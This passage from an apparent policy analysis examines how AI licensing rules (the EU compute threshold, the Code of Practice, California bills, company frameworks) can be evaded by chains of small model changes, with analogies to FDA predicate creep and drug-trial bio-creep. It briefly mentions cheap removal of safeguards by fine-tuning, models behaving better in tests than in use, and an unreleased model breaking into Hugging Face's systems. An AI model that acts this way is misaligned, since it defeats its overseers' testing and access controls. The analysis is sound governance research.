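The rule is partly defensible. One of the Commission's reasons for it is that an original provider can't reasonably foresee the effect of a change above the threshold, which suggests that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller changes and cover them in its own assessment. The one-third figure is also only an indicator, so the Commission could still decide that a small but dangerous change was significant. But modifiers will plan around the figure, and the Commission encourages this in its published answers by describing the figure as the specific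 circumstance in which a modifier becomes a provider.

The line now has practical consequences because the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

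### Four modifiers in a row

Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations and publishes that figure, which puts the one-third threshold at 10^25. Four companies then fine-tune the model in turn, each starting from the version the previous one released and using 0.9 × 10^25 operations. Together they use 3.6 × 10^25 operations, more than the original developer did, but each stays below the threshold.

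The July 2025 guidelines don't specify whether to add successive changes together. They also don't define "original model", which could mean the model at the start of the chain or the one that each modifier received. The table shows the threshold under each reading, in units of 10^25 operations.

| Modifier | Total compute before the change | Compute used for the change | Line, if "original" means the first model | Line, if "original" means the model received |
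|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Second | 3.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Third | 4.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Fourth | 5.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

Nobody becomes a provider under either reading. If "original" means the model received, the threshold also rises at every step, so later modifiers can make larger changes. Four modifiers who each stayed just below it could multiply the total compute by almost (4/3)^4, or about 3.2, raising it from 3 × 10^25 operations to nearly 9.5 × 10^25. If the rule added up every change since the first model, the second company would already be over the threshold, because the changes would total 1.8 × 10^25 operations.

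This is predicate creep again, but a different company makes each change. It may be harder to notice than in a chain of devices from one manufacturer, because the fourth company may never have dealt with the first. The guidelines don't require any of the four to evaluate the model for systemic risk. They do require it of the original developer, which probably didn't foresee all four changes.

Measurement error makes the threshold less exact. The European Commission accepts compute estimates that the provider believes are accurate to within 30%. A company that reports 0.9 × 10^25 may have used up to 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

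An earlier draft, the European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines to clarify the scope* (April 2025), was stricter with large models. It proposed a fixed limit of about 3 × 10^24 operations for changes to models with systemic risk, which all four companies would have exceeded.

The draft also included a test based on the combined compute of the original training and the modification. Suppose a model took 8 × 10^24 operations to train, which is below the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25, and a modifier adds 2.5 × 10^24, bringing the total to 1.05 × 10^25. Under the draft, the modifier would have become the provider of a model with systemic risk if it knew the original figure or could reasonably have been expected to know it. The European Commission explained that nobody would otherwise have assessed the systemic risk of such a model, because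 the original was exempt. The final guidelines omit this test. The modifier in this example would normally have no duties as a provider, because it used less than a third of the original training compute (about 2.7 × 10^24).

When the AI Office wrote the draft, it assumed that no downstream change yet made a significant difference to systemic risk. That may have been reasonable for the amount of extra training that modifiers were doing, but it is harder to accept for the removal of safeguards, which researchers had already done cheaply.

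### Fine-tuning compute in California

California's SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. This total combines the compute from the original training run and from "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications the developer applies" to an earlier foundation model.

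After four modifiers, the model in the example has used 6.6 × 10^25 operations in total. If more companies modify it in turn, with changes of the same size, the eighth modifier will take the total to 10.2 × 10^25, just over the threshold. Counting the total is an improvement on the EU rule, because a long enough series of small changes eventually produces a frontier model.

The eighth company may still have no duties. SB 53 regulates "frontier developers", and a company qualifies only if it "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. The eighth company used only 0.9 × 10^25 itself. On the most natural reading, neither it nor anyone else in the chain is a frontier developer. A court might instead attribute the whole total to the last company, since the definition of a frontier model includes the original training run. The commentary *More on SB 53* argues that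 the law needs to be clearer about changes by third parties. The legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks, and that more legislation might then be necessary.

SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, had a separate rule for modifiers. In the version described by a California Assembly analysis, a fine-tune of a model above the bill's compute and cost thresholds was itself covered if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations. A later version kept that figure but, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*, covered only modifiers who spent at least $10 million of their own on additional compute. Several modifiers could each have spent $9 million without reaching that limit.

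SB 1047 would also have required the original developer to take steps against downstream misuse, whereas SB 53 imposes no downstream liability on developers, as Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains. An earlier draft of SB 1047, summarised by the California Legislature, based one exemption on whether a model could have a hazardous capability after allowing for a safety margin and for changes after training. The bill failed, but a capability licence could use the same test.

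### Testing the changed model

The obvious way to catch dangerous changes that use little compute is to add a capability trigger to the compute trigger. A modifier would need a full review if its change used a lot of compute or if the changed model crossed a threshold on a dangerous task. In the opening example, a fine-tune that raised a model's score from 40 to 52 would trigger a full review however little compute it used.

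*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, describes two ways to measure such a change. A tester can compare the two models' behaviour, using either their scores on a range of abilities or their answers to individual questions. Comparing answers can reveal changes that don't show up in the scores, for example when a model gets better at chemistry and worse at history but keeps the same average. The easier way is to use a proxy, such as the amount of compute or data, but experiments must first show that the proxy predicts changes in behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues don't propose a threshold for either method. They see no objective point at which a changed model becomes a different one, and they leave the choice to policymakers.

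For a licence, the choice is somewhat easier. The regulator only has to decide whether a fine-tune is dangerous enough to belong in a higher tier, not whether it is a new model in general. To do that, the regulator can reuse the tests and thresholds it applied to the original model.

The difficulty is cost. A modifier can only run the tests after making the change, and a small company may not be able to afford them or know how to conduct them. Nobody could fully review hundreds of thousands of models. Williams and colleagues therefore suggest a series of questions to find the few that need attention:

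1. Is the original model already regulated? If not, the modifier has no duties.
2. Has the modifier knowingly made a significant change to the safeguards? If so, it has duties.
3. If not, does it have another reason to think the change could create an unacceptable risk? Reasons could include a warning from the original developer, much better performance on tasks relevant to a high-risk field, or a large amount of compute.

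A modifier caught by the second or third question would register with the regulator and describe the change and its plans for the model. It would then have to show either that the risk is still acceptable or that it has taken effective precautions, such as adding safeguards or restricting where people can use the model.

This is a better filter than compute alone because it catches the deliberate removal of safeguards, however little compute that takes, but it has two gaps. First, someone who weakens safeguards by accident may have no reason to suspect it, so the original developer or the regulator should supply a quick automated test that every modifier can run. The second gap comes from the filter's first question, which Williams and colleagues include so that the rules for modifiers don't extend regulation to models that would otherwise be exempt. The question also excludes any change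 that lifts an unregulated model over a threshold, which they accept could happen in theory. In a tiered licence, the regulator could close this gap by applying the capability trigger to changed models in every tier, including the lowest, and to changes that bring an exempt model close to the first threshold.

### Duties for original developers and small modifiers

The original developer is usually better placed than a modifier to find out what a change could do, because it has the staff, the money and detailed knowledge of the model. Williams and colleagues expect that regulating original developers will be necessary, and think regulation should require them to consider likely modifications when they assess a model's risks.

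A developer could fine-tune its own model on dangerous material, remove the safeguards, give the model good tools and then test it. If the original scores 40 and the most dangerous version scores 48, the regulator should use 48 to place the model in a tier. The gap between the two scores acts as a buffer for changes other people are likely to make.

A buffer has to allow for more than one modifier. If the developer tests only what a single company could do with 0.9 × 10^25 operations, the result may be a poor guide to what four companies could do in a row. Pacchiardi and colleagues also know of no technique that can guarantee how far a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour, and doubt that one will appear soon. The developer's tests can therefore show that certain changes are dangerous, but not that all other changes of the same size are safe.

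If the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can check who its customers are, inspect their training data and cut off anyone who breaks the rules. A rule could require it to block fine-tuning that uses more than, say, 10% of the original compute unless the customer passes extra checks. The developer can also add up a customer's successive fine-tunes, since they all run on its servers. The GPT-4 experiment shows that customers can evade some of these controls, but the controls are still much better than none.

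Relying only on original developers has drawbacks. A developer that is liable for other people's changes may forbid them, which would increase its market power and block useful work. Monitoring those changes closely also means reading customers' data. And if the law doesn't cover modifiers at all, the regulator can't act against one directly. Williams and colleagues point out that a developer could exploit this by setting up a subsidiary to do training that the parent company isn't allowed to do, unless the law treats related companies as one.

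Outsiders who make minor changes to a model should still have some light duties. They could register, name the model they started from and describe what they changed, which would also help the regulator keep a record of the model's lineage. The duties should depend on how significant the change is, not on the size of the company, because a single person can remove a model's safeguards, while a large bank may only train a model to write in its house style.

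Aviation regulators already distinguish minor changes to an aircraft from major ones. Any company that wants to make a major change to a certified design, such as fitting new wingtips, needs a *supplemental type certificate*. To get one, it must show how the change affects the whole aircraft, not only that the new part works. An extensive redesign may need a new certificate. A similar rule for AI would require whoever makes such a change to test the changed model as a whole. This matters because familiar features can be dangerous in combination, as they were in the ASR XL hip.

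Some governments may prefer to avoid new duties for modifiers and rely on voluntary guidance and lawsuits. Williams and colleagues support guidance as an immediate step, and would add duties for modifiers only if monitoring shows a need. They found surprisingly few verifiable cases of harm from modified models, perhaps because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm. Waiting for evidence makes sense for ordinary harms, since the rules could burden thousands of small firms, but less so for help with a biological weapon, where the first clear case could be a catastrophe. Lawsuits have the same weakness because they begin after the damage is done.

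### Models that anyone can download

Most of these remedies assume that someone keeps control of the model. When a developer releases an *open-weight* model, anyone can download its parameters (also called weights), then run and change the model on their own computers. The developer can't see who is fine-tuning it or stop them, and may never learn that a chain of four modifiers exists.

A licence also gives a regulator much less control after an open release. The regulator can withdraw permission and order the developer to take down the official download, but copies will remain in many countries. It therefore has to make its main decision before release. It should test the model without safeguards and after a serious attempt to fine-tune it for dangerous tasks, and it should apply a larger buffer than it would for a model that stays on the developer's servers.

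That will put some open-weight models in a higher tier than closed models with the same original score. Open-source developers may consider this unfair, and it would hinder some safety work. Outside researchers use open models to find safety problems and develop fixes, and a modifier with full access to a model can test it more thoroughly than one who works through a developer's service. But open models also carry more risk, since the developer of a closed model can respond to a newly discovered danger by changing the model or cutting off access.

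Under the European Commission's guidelines, providers of free and open-source models don't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. This exemption applies only if anyone may freely modify the model, so a developer whose terms limited fine-tuning would probably lose it. Providers of models with systemic risk have the full set of duties, whether the model is open or closed.

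Even if the original provider bears full duties, the regulator still has to deal with people who modify the model later. Law-abiding companies will register and test their models if the law requires it, but people who want a model for an attack won't. Enforcing the rules through the websites that host models may be more practical, because there are fewer websites than modifiers. The websites could require each uploader to name the parent model and report any change to its safeguards, and could run a quick test on versions of the most capable models. Williams and colleagues leave the regulation of such websites for further research. Regulating them wouldn't stop people from sharing dangerous versions privately, so if a few cheap changes could turn an open-weight model into a serious weapon, the regulator would have to refuse its open release.

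## Successor models and updates from the same developer

Changes to a model are easier to regulate in some ways when the original developer makes them, because the regulator knows who is responsible, can require tests before each release and can add up the compute used across all of them. But a developer may release several versions a year, and fully reviewing each one would take staff time that the regulator needs for the changes that matter.

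A new version should need a new licence when the evidence behind the old licence no longer describes it. This rule is hard to apply because someone has to judge whether the old evidence is out of date before anyone has gathered much new evidence.

### The European lifecycle rule

Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model's *lifecycle* begins with its large pre-training run, which gives the model its general abilities. Everything the provider later does to the model belongs to the same lifecycle, whether before or after release. The Commission chose this broad definition because developers use overlapping techniques, such as merging and distillation, that leave no clear boundary between one model and the next. The law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that the provider's own later work therefore never creates a new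 model, and that the one-third rule applies only to outsiders.

Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, then uses another 6 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning over two years. The final version has used three times the original compute and may be far more capable, but under the guidelines it is still the same model. An outsider doing the same reinforcement learning would have become the provider of a new model after using a little over 10^25 operations. A second pre-training run by the original developer starts a new lifecycle even if the result is almost identical to the first model.

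The provider's duties last as long as the model does. The provider must keep the technical documentation up to date and continue to apply its copyright policy. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must also assess and reduce that risk continuously, with more thorough work at regular intervals and before key decisions.

Training compute also adds up across updates. A provider whose model starts below 10^25 operations has to keep tracking the total, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has reached or will reach that threshold. In an earlier example, a model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations received another 2.5 × 10^24, bringing the total to 1.05 × 10^25. The original developer would have to notify the Commission after making that change, though an outside modifier would normally have no provider duties.

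A provider can also persuade the Commission that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk. The provider must then notify the Commission again if any of the facts behind that decision change substantially. Changes are measured against the facts at the time of the decision, however many versions the provider has released since.

The guidelines don't bind providers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Treating all versions as one model does little harm under the AI Act, because the Act has no approval step. If a licence did the same, approval of a version that scored 40 would also cover a later version that scored 60. A licensing law could copy the continuing duties, but the permission should cover something narrower than all versions of a model.

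### When the Code of Practice requires a new assessment

Companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the Commission released in July 2025. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, considered its safety chapter the clearest statement up to then of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. The code, written by working group chairs Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, requires a full assessment before release. The company identifies the systemic risks, analyses them, decides whether they are acceptable and adds safeguards if they are not. It explains its decision to the AI Office in a *Model Report*.

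After release, the company runs lighter tests, often automated, at trigger points it chooses, which can depend on factors such as time, training compute or the number of people with access. It must update the Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to think that its justification for accepting the risks no longer holds. These grounds include a serious incident, a better test that casts doubt on the old results, and a material change in the model's abilities, which could come from further training, new tools or more computing power for each answer. Before releasing a deliberate change that requires a report update, the company must finish a new full assessment, though it can reuse any parts of the old one that are still appropriate.

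The company also has to send the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months. An update can therefore fall due even if the company considered none of its small changes material. The company can skip the update if the model hasn't changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model qualifies under the comparison clause described below for every systemic risk the company has identified.

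Small changes made between reports can count together, because the company has to ask whether its latest justification still holds, and not only whether the newest change was large. But each updated report becomes the new baseline, much as each clearance does under the FDA's 2017 guidance. The European version is safer because an update rests on a full assessment of the current model, though the company itself judges which changes are material.

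### "Similarly safe or safer" models

The Code exempts a model from some duties if it is no more dangerous than one the company has already assessed, called the *safe reference model*. The exemption applies to each risk separately, so a new model might qualify for it on biological weapons but not on cyberattacks.

A reference model has to meet three conditions:

1. It has been through the full assessment, the company found its risks acceptable and the AI Office has its Model Report. A model that was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 can skip this step.
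2. The company knows enough about its design, abilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the company's own models. For another developer's model, the company needs all the information that a full assessment would take, including the parameters.
3. There is no other reason to think that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model then has to meet three of its own:

1. The company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
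2. It scores no higher than the reference model on any relevant lightweight benchmark, apart from a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard minor gains in ability that don't materially increase the risk.
3. No known difference between the models, such as a new design or weaker safeguards, could foreseeably increase the risk by a material amount.

The company has to leave a safety margin wide enough to cover errors in its tests and gaps in its knowledge of the reference model. It must also justify the comparison in the new model's Model Report.

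The company doesn't need independent outside evaluators to test the new model before release, which is the largest saving. It also doesn't have to give them free access afterwards or publish a summary of the Model Report. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the company can skip the six-monthly update, and if all its models qualify, it needn't publish a summary of its safety framework. Internal testing and the Model Report itself are still compulsory. The company's duties for the reference model aren't reduced by using it as a reference.

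METR, a research group that tests AI models, wrote a sample company framework based on an earlier draft of the Code. The sample framework let a company skip some or all of the steps for a "safely derived" model, meaning a minor modification of one it had already assessed. The final version of the clause doesn't require the new model to be derived from the earlier one, so a company can compare two models from separate training runs, just as a device manufacturer can cite a competitor's product as its predicate.

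| | Predicate for a US medical device | Safe reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence it needs | Any legally marketed device will usually do, including one cleared by comparison | A full assessment, unless it was on the market before July 2025 |
| Who chooses it | The manufacturer | The developer |
| What the comparison covers | The whole device and its intended use | One systemic risk at a time |
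| Permitted difference | New technology, if it raises no different questions and the data show equivalence | Negligible or minor gains that don't materially increase the risk |
| What the comparison saves | Premarket approval, and usually clinical data | Outside evaluation, some reporting and publication |
| Who accepts the comparison | The FDA, before sale | The developer, which justifies it to the AI Office |
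| If the earlier product proves unsafe | Later clearances normally stand | The developer has six months to find another reference or complete the skipped steps |

The European clause is stricter than 510(k) in most respects, and the rule in the last row fixes one of the worst problems with surgical mesh, where new products kept their clearances after an ancestor was recalled. The clause is weaker in one important way, because the developer itself decides that the two models are similar. The AI Office can challenge that decision, but the model may already be on sale by then.

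The exception for models from before July 2025 repeats what Congress did in 1976, when it let existing medical devices become predicates without proper assessment. This probably matters less for AI, because frontier models have improved so much since July 2025 that a new one will score well above any of these older models. The exception therefore mainly helps small models.

A greater worry is the use of lightweight benchmarks. On a test that has become too easy, such as Cybench, two models will get similar scores even if one is much better at real attacks. The Code requires benchmarks that are at least state of the art, so a company that relied on a test that was too easy would be breaking the Code. A regulator should also reject any comparison in which both scores are close to the maximum.

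### Whether an excused model can become a reference

Predicate creep requires a chain of comparisons, which can form only if a model excused by comparison can later be used to excuse another. The Code doesn't expressly forbid this. Whether it is allowed depends on what counts as having "completed" the full assessment, which any reference model released since July 2025 must have done.

The clause on similar models ends by requiring a company to finish the work it skipped, including "all previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment, if its reference model loses its status and it can't find another. So a model that has used an exemption still has parts of the full assessment left to complete, and it can't be a reference model for that risk. On this reading, no chain of comparisons can form, because every model is compared directly with one that had the full assessment or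 predates the Code.

The first reading fits the Code's wording better, and Samwald and colleagues also tell companies to interpret the Code in light of its aim, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. But a company could reasonably argue the opposite. The Code requires a full assessment before every release, so a company that uses a permitted exemption has arguably done everything required of it. The Code also excuses a company that searches for qualified outside evaluators and finds none, and it would be odd if that company could never use its model as a reference.

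Suppose a fully assessed model scores 40, the threshold is 50, and companies treat a gain of 1 point as negligible. On the first reading, each version is compared with the fully assessed model, so a version that scores 41 can skip outside evaluation but one that scores 42 can't. On the second, the developer can compare the version at 42 with the one at 41, and ten such steps reach the threshold without outside evaluation of any model after the first. A licensing law should state that a model excused by comparison can't be used to excuse another.

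The developer could still use the version at 41 as the next reference, but only after giving it a full assessment.

### What makes companies test again

Company frameworks address the same question with several kinds of trigger. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a later template for companies that follow the Code, suggests running lighter tests each time effective compute doubles and after each phase of training that follows pre-training. (*Effective compute* counts improvements in training methods as if they were extra compute.) The template also calls for tests before the company gives a model new tools, opens it to new teams or uses it for important internal work. These last triggers are valuable because such changes can raise the risk without any training.

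OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, requires OpenAI to run tests that work at scale before it deploys any model the framework covers. OpenAI decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model may have reached a new risk tier. High scores don't prove that the model has reached the tier, so OpenAI also considers slower evidence, such as attempts by human experts to misuse the model and detailed tests by outsiders. This method is better at detecting small improvements that add up over several versions than comparing each model with the previous one, because the threshold scores don't rise as models improve.

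The framework also treats the result of one round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, since better tools and methods may later get it to do more. A result can therefore go out of date even if the model doesn't change, which is a good reason to put an expiry date on test results and on any licence that depends on them.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) covers new or updated deployments that have a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, such as incremental updates that bring unexpectedly large gains in ability. But a company can't tell that a gain is unexpectedly large without running some tests, so every update needs at least a quick check. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It had found that an upcoming system, Astra, might have reached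 its critical threshold for cyberattacks, and another unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face's systems.

Anthropic now relies on *Risk Reports*, which describe the safety of its models as a group at the time of publication. When it introduced them in February 2026, it planned to publish one every three to six months. In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic suggests that a developer might provide one analysis for a broad category of models instead of a new one for each release. That would save much repeated work, and a report on the whole group could reveal a gradual change that a series of separate comparisons would miss. But a regulator that adopted the idea would have to specify which releases can't wait for the next report.

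Outside review of these reports is limited. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic commits to an independent review if it has significantly redacted the report and has a "highly capable" model, which is a very high bar. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, must approve a report if the decision to proceed rests partly on Anthropic adding little to the risk other companies already cause.

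### Anthropic's older rule

Anthropic's 2025 policy had a more precise trigger. It required a comprehensive assessment of any new version that was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had one. A version qualified if automated tests in risky subjects showed a gain equivalent to at least four times the effective compute, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated. Anthropic measured the six months in calendar time because it had no good way to measure the effect of those improvements. Its original 2023 policy set the interval at three months.

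The rule's best feature was that it measured gains from the last comprehensively assessed model rather than from the previous version. Suppose each new version increases effective compute by a factor of 1.3. No release would ever reach the factor of four if it were compared only with the version before it. But the fifth version after the assessed model has 3.7 times that model's effective compute, and the sixth has 4.8 times, so the sixth needs a new assessment.

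The six-month clause covered gains that the compute measure might miss, such as better tools or instructions. It may also have been stricter than the compute threshold. If a company's effective compute grows 9-fold in a year, the rate Anthropic uses as an example in its current policy, it triples in six months and quadruples in about seven and a half, so the company would reach the time limit first.

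Under the rule, automated tests might miss a gain in the one skill that mattered, and a factor of four is a lot for a model already close to a threshold. Six months is also a long time when several versions come out each year. Even so, the rule would be easier to enforce than a duty to reassess after "material" changes, because an inspector could check the date of the last comprehensive assessment.

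### From Claude Opus 4 to Mythos 5.1

Two runs of Anthropic releases show how a model's distance from a threshold affects the case for relying on earlier results. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025, after a comprehensive assessment, and provisionally gave it the safeguards for the lower biology threshold. Claude Opus 4.1 followed on August 5. In an addendum to the Opus 4 system card, the document that reports a model's safety tests, Anthropic said that the new version met neither condition of the "notably more capable" rule. Its policy therefore required no further testing, but the company ran automated tests and kept the same safeguards.

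Anthropic therefore assessed Opus 4 comprehensively and relied largely on that assessment for Opus 4.1. This was reasonable because the releases were less than eleven weeks apart and the gains were small. Opus 4.1 also already had the stronger safeguards, so an error would have mattered only if the model had reached the next threshold. But Anthropic described the automated tests as voluntary. A licence should make them compulsory, because they are the main evidence that a change was small.

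The Mythos 5 series of 2026 was much closer to the higher biology threshold, and Anthropic was less sure of its judgements there. MCNAIR's review of Mythos 5.1 noted that gathering the evidence again for each version was slow.

Earlier results are weaker support for an updated model when the previous version was close to a threshold. A gain of 2 points hardly matters if the model was 20 points below the threshold, but puts it in a higher tier if it was 1 point below. How many earlier results a developer can reuse should therefore depend on the distance to the threshold as well as the size of the change. A regulator should also require the developer to name the version that produced each result, so that readers can see which evidence is new.

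### Changes the FDA approves in advance

Manufacturers of AI medical devices often want to retrain them on new data, and under the ordinary rules each significant change needs a new filing. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a *predetermined change control plan*. When a manufacturer first applies, it describes the changes it expects to make. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without filing again.

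The FDA's guidance for AI software, finalised in December 2024, divides a plan into three parts. The first describes each planned change. The second explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain and test the software, and release the update, and it states the results each new version must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks. Each change must keep the device within its intended use and be specific enough to test. If a retrained version fails its tests, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. The ordinary rules apply to any change outside the plan.

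In a 2019 discussion paper, the agency illustrated these limits with an app that helps dermatologists assess photographs of skin lesions. The manufacturer could plan to make the app work on more types of smartphone, as long as it still met its performance targets. The manufacturer couldn't use the plan to release a version for patients, who might misunderstand the results in ways that a dermatologist wouldn't.

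Plans also include protections against accumulated change. The manufacturer has to compare the device with and without each modification and consider the combined effect of all of them. Under the 2022 law, only the version that the FDA cleared or approved, without changes made later under the plan, can serve as a predicate. In an ordinary 510(k), earlier unfiled changes can become part of the next baseline. The law prevents this for planned changes, and an AI licence could use the same rule.

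Plans are still fairly uncommon. Almarie and colleagues found them in about one in six of the public summaries for AI devices authorised in 2024. The final guidance arrived only at the end of that year, which may partly explain the low number. The late guidance also means there is little experience of how devices perform after several rounds of planned changes.

### Whether advance approval suits general-purpose models

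This kind of plan suits a device with one job. The manufacturer of a program that detects lung nodules can test every new version on the same scans and count the nodules it misses. But the developer of a general-purpose model often can't predict which abilities further training will produce, so it can't list them for a regulator to approve. It also can't assume that better performance is harmless, because a model that improves at programming may also improve at hacking.

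A plan could still work if it limited the results of a change as well as its type. It might cover compressing the model to cut running costs, adding a language, correcting false refusals or fixing a security flaw. After each change, the developer would repeat the dangerous-capability tests with safeguards off, test the safeguards separately and compare the results with those of the licensed version. If the licensed version scored 40 on a dangerous-capability test, the plan might allow scores up to 42. A version that scored 43 would need a full review, whether it was the first update or the tenth.

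The plan should exclude large amounts of new training, powerful new tools and a move from restricted to public access. That would leave out most major successor models, which developers release mainly to offer greater capability. But the plan could cover many of the small updates in between, and covering those would save the most repeated work.

The plan would also need stronger checks than the FDA's plans, because an advanced AI model, unlike a medical device, may behave better in tests than in use. The developer would also run most of the tests and have money at stake if an update failed. The regulator should therefore receive every result, including those for versions the developer didn't release, and should repeat some of the tests without warning. It should also set an end date for the plan, because a score of 42 may mean something different a year later, when users have better tools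 for getting more out of the same model.

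## Rules that stop small changes adding up

A limit on each change doesn't limit the total, since *n* steps of *d* points add up to *n* × *d*. Suppose models enter a higher tier at 60, and a regulator has fully reviewed a model that scores 45. The developer then releases four updates, each 5 points better than the last. The regulator could apply any of three rules:

1. Each version may gain up to 5 points on the previous one.
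2. The total gain since the last full review may not exceed 8 points. The reviewed version is the *fixed baseline*, and the 8 points are the *cumulative change limit*.
3. Any model that scores 55 or more takes on the heavier duties, whatever its history. This is an absolute test with a margin of 5 points.

| Version | Score | Gain since full review | Previous-version rule | Cumulative limit of 8 | Absolute test at 55 |
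|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed model | 45 | 0 | – | – | – |
| First update | 50 | 5 | Allowed | Allowed | Lower tier |
| Second update | 55 | 10 | Allowed | Full review | Heavier duties |
| Third update | 60 | 15 | Allowed | Full review | Heavier duties |
| Fourth update | 65 | 20 | Allowed | Full review | Heavier duties |

The previous-version rule never stops the developer, even after the model has passed the threshold. The other two rules stop the developer at the second update. Smaller updates wouldn't help the developer much, because even with 1-point updates, the cumulative limit would still require a full review at 54.

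The second and third rules give the same result here only because of where the model started. A model that starts at 20 needs a full review at 30 under the cumulative limit, although it is far from dangerous by this measure. A model that starts at 54 can reach 62 before the cumulative limit applies, and only the absolute test prevents that. But the absolute test covers only the abilities it measures, and a large total change suggests that the rest of the old review, such as the evidence on safeguards, may also be out of date. A licence therefore needs both rules, and should set the cumulative limit at 8 points or the distance to the action line, whichever is smaller.

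### When the steps are smaller than the test error

*Mapping the Predicate Chain of 510(k) Devices* (Robles, 2021) compares the problem to adding sugar to coffee one granule at a time. Nobody can taste the difference between one cup and the next, but after thousands of granules the coffee is obviously sweeter.

A test score has the same limitation. Suppose each score has a standard error of 4 points. The difference between two scores then has a standard error of √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points, which is larger than the 5-point step. If the regulator objects only to a statistically significant gain, the measured gain has to exceed about 9.3 points, which would happen by chance 5% of the time with an unchanged model. A model with a true gain of 5 points would exceed that threshold 22% of the time, and one with a true gain of 2 points would exceed it 10% of the time. But if the regulator compares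 the fourth update with the reviewed model, the true gain is 20 points, and the test will detect it 97% of the time.

The regulator could instead require the developer to prove that the total gain is below 8 points. Even a version that scored the same as the baseline would fail this test, because its true gain might be as high as 9.3 points. Halving the error takes about four times as many test runs, so a tight cumulative limit works only if the budget covers enough of them.

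### The same fault in drug trials

When a good treatment exists, it is usually unethical to give patients a placebo instead, so researchers compare a new drug with the existing one. This is called a *non-inferiority trial*, and it is meant to show that the new drug isn't worse by more than a set margin. If each new drug is slightly worse than the last and becomes the standard for the next trial, doctors could end up with a drug that doesn't work. Statisticians call this *bio-creep*.

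In *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010) simulated how often bio-creep would happen. Each run began with a trial of an effective drug against a placebo. Patients on the placebo had the bad outcome, such as death, at 1.5 times the rate of patients on the drug. The simulation then compared ten new drugs, one after another, with the current standard. A new drug was approved if the data showed, with statistical confidence, that it kept at least half of the standard's effect. If its estimated effect was also larger than the standard's, it usually became the next standard.

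Everson-Stewart and Emerson ran each scenario 1,000 times. They counted a drug as ineffective if the placebo rate was no more than 1.1 times the drug's rate, and as harmful if patients did worse on the drug than on the placebo. The table gives the highest rates they found under each set of conditions, in trials that stopped after 100 outcomes.

| Conditions | Runs that approved an ineffective drug | Runs that approved a harmful drug |
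|---|---|---|
| Each drug works equally well in every trial | 6.0% | 1.0% |
| The share of patients who can benefit varies at random | 13.3% | 3.1% |
| That share falls steadily from 95% to 45% | 16.3% | 4.9% |
| The share falls, and analysts ignore the uncertainty about the standard's effect | 48% | 36% |

Bio-creep was rare under good conditions. In many scenarios it never happened, and the standard drug tended to alternate between getting better and getting worse. Part of the protection came from how the analysis handled uncertainty. The analyst estimates a new drug's effect against a placebo by adding its effect relative to the standard to the standard's own effect against a placebo, which combines the uncertainties of both estimates. Estimates for drugs late in a chain are therefore more uncertain, which makes those drugs harder to use as easy comparisons. Even when Everson-Stewart and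 Emerson let companies choose the standard that gave a useless drug its best chance, the choice made almost no difference.

The protection depended on the *constancy assumption*, that a drug works as well in the new trial as it did in the old one. When this assumption failed, larger trials helped less. With 500 outcomes per trial, the 6.0% in the first row fell to 1.0%, but the 16.3% in the third row fell only to 10.2%. In the scenario that Everson-Stewart and Emerson examined most closely, ineffective drugs typically first appeared around the ninth of the eleven trials. The chains that produced them tended to begin with a trial that overestimated the first drug's effect.

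Poorly run trials add to the risk. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* examines a standard analysis that counts patients in the group they were first assigned to. It reports that if only 10% of patients switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly accepting a worse drug can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. Switching makes the two groups look more alike, much as weak testing makes two AI models look alike.

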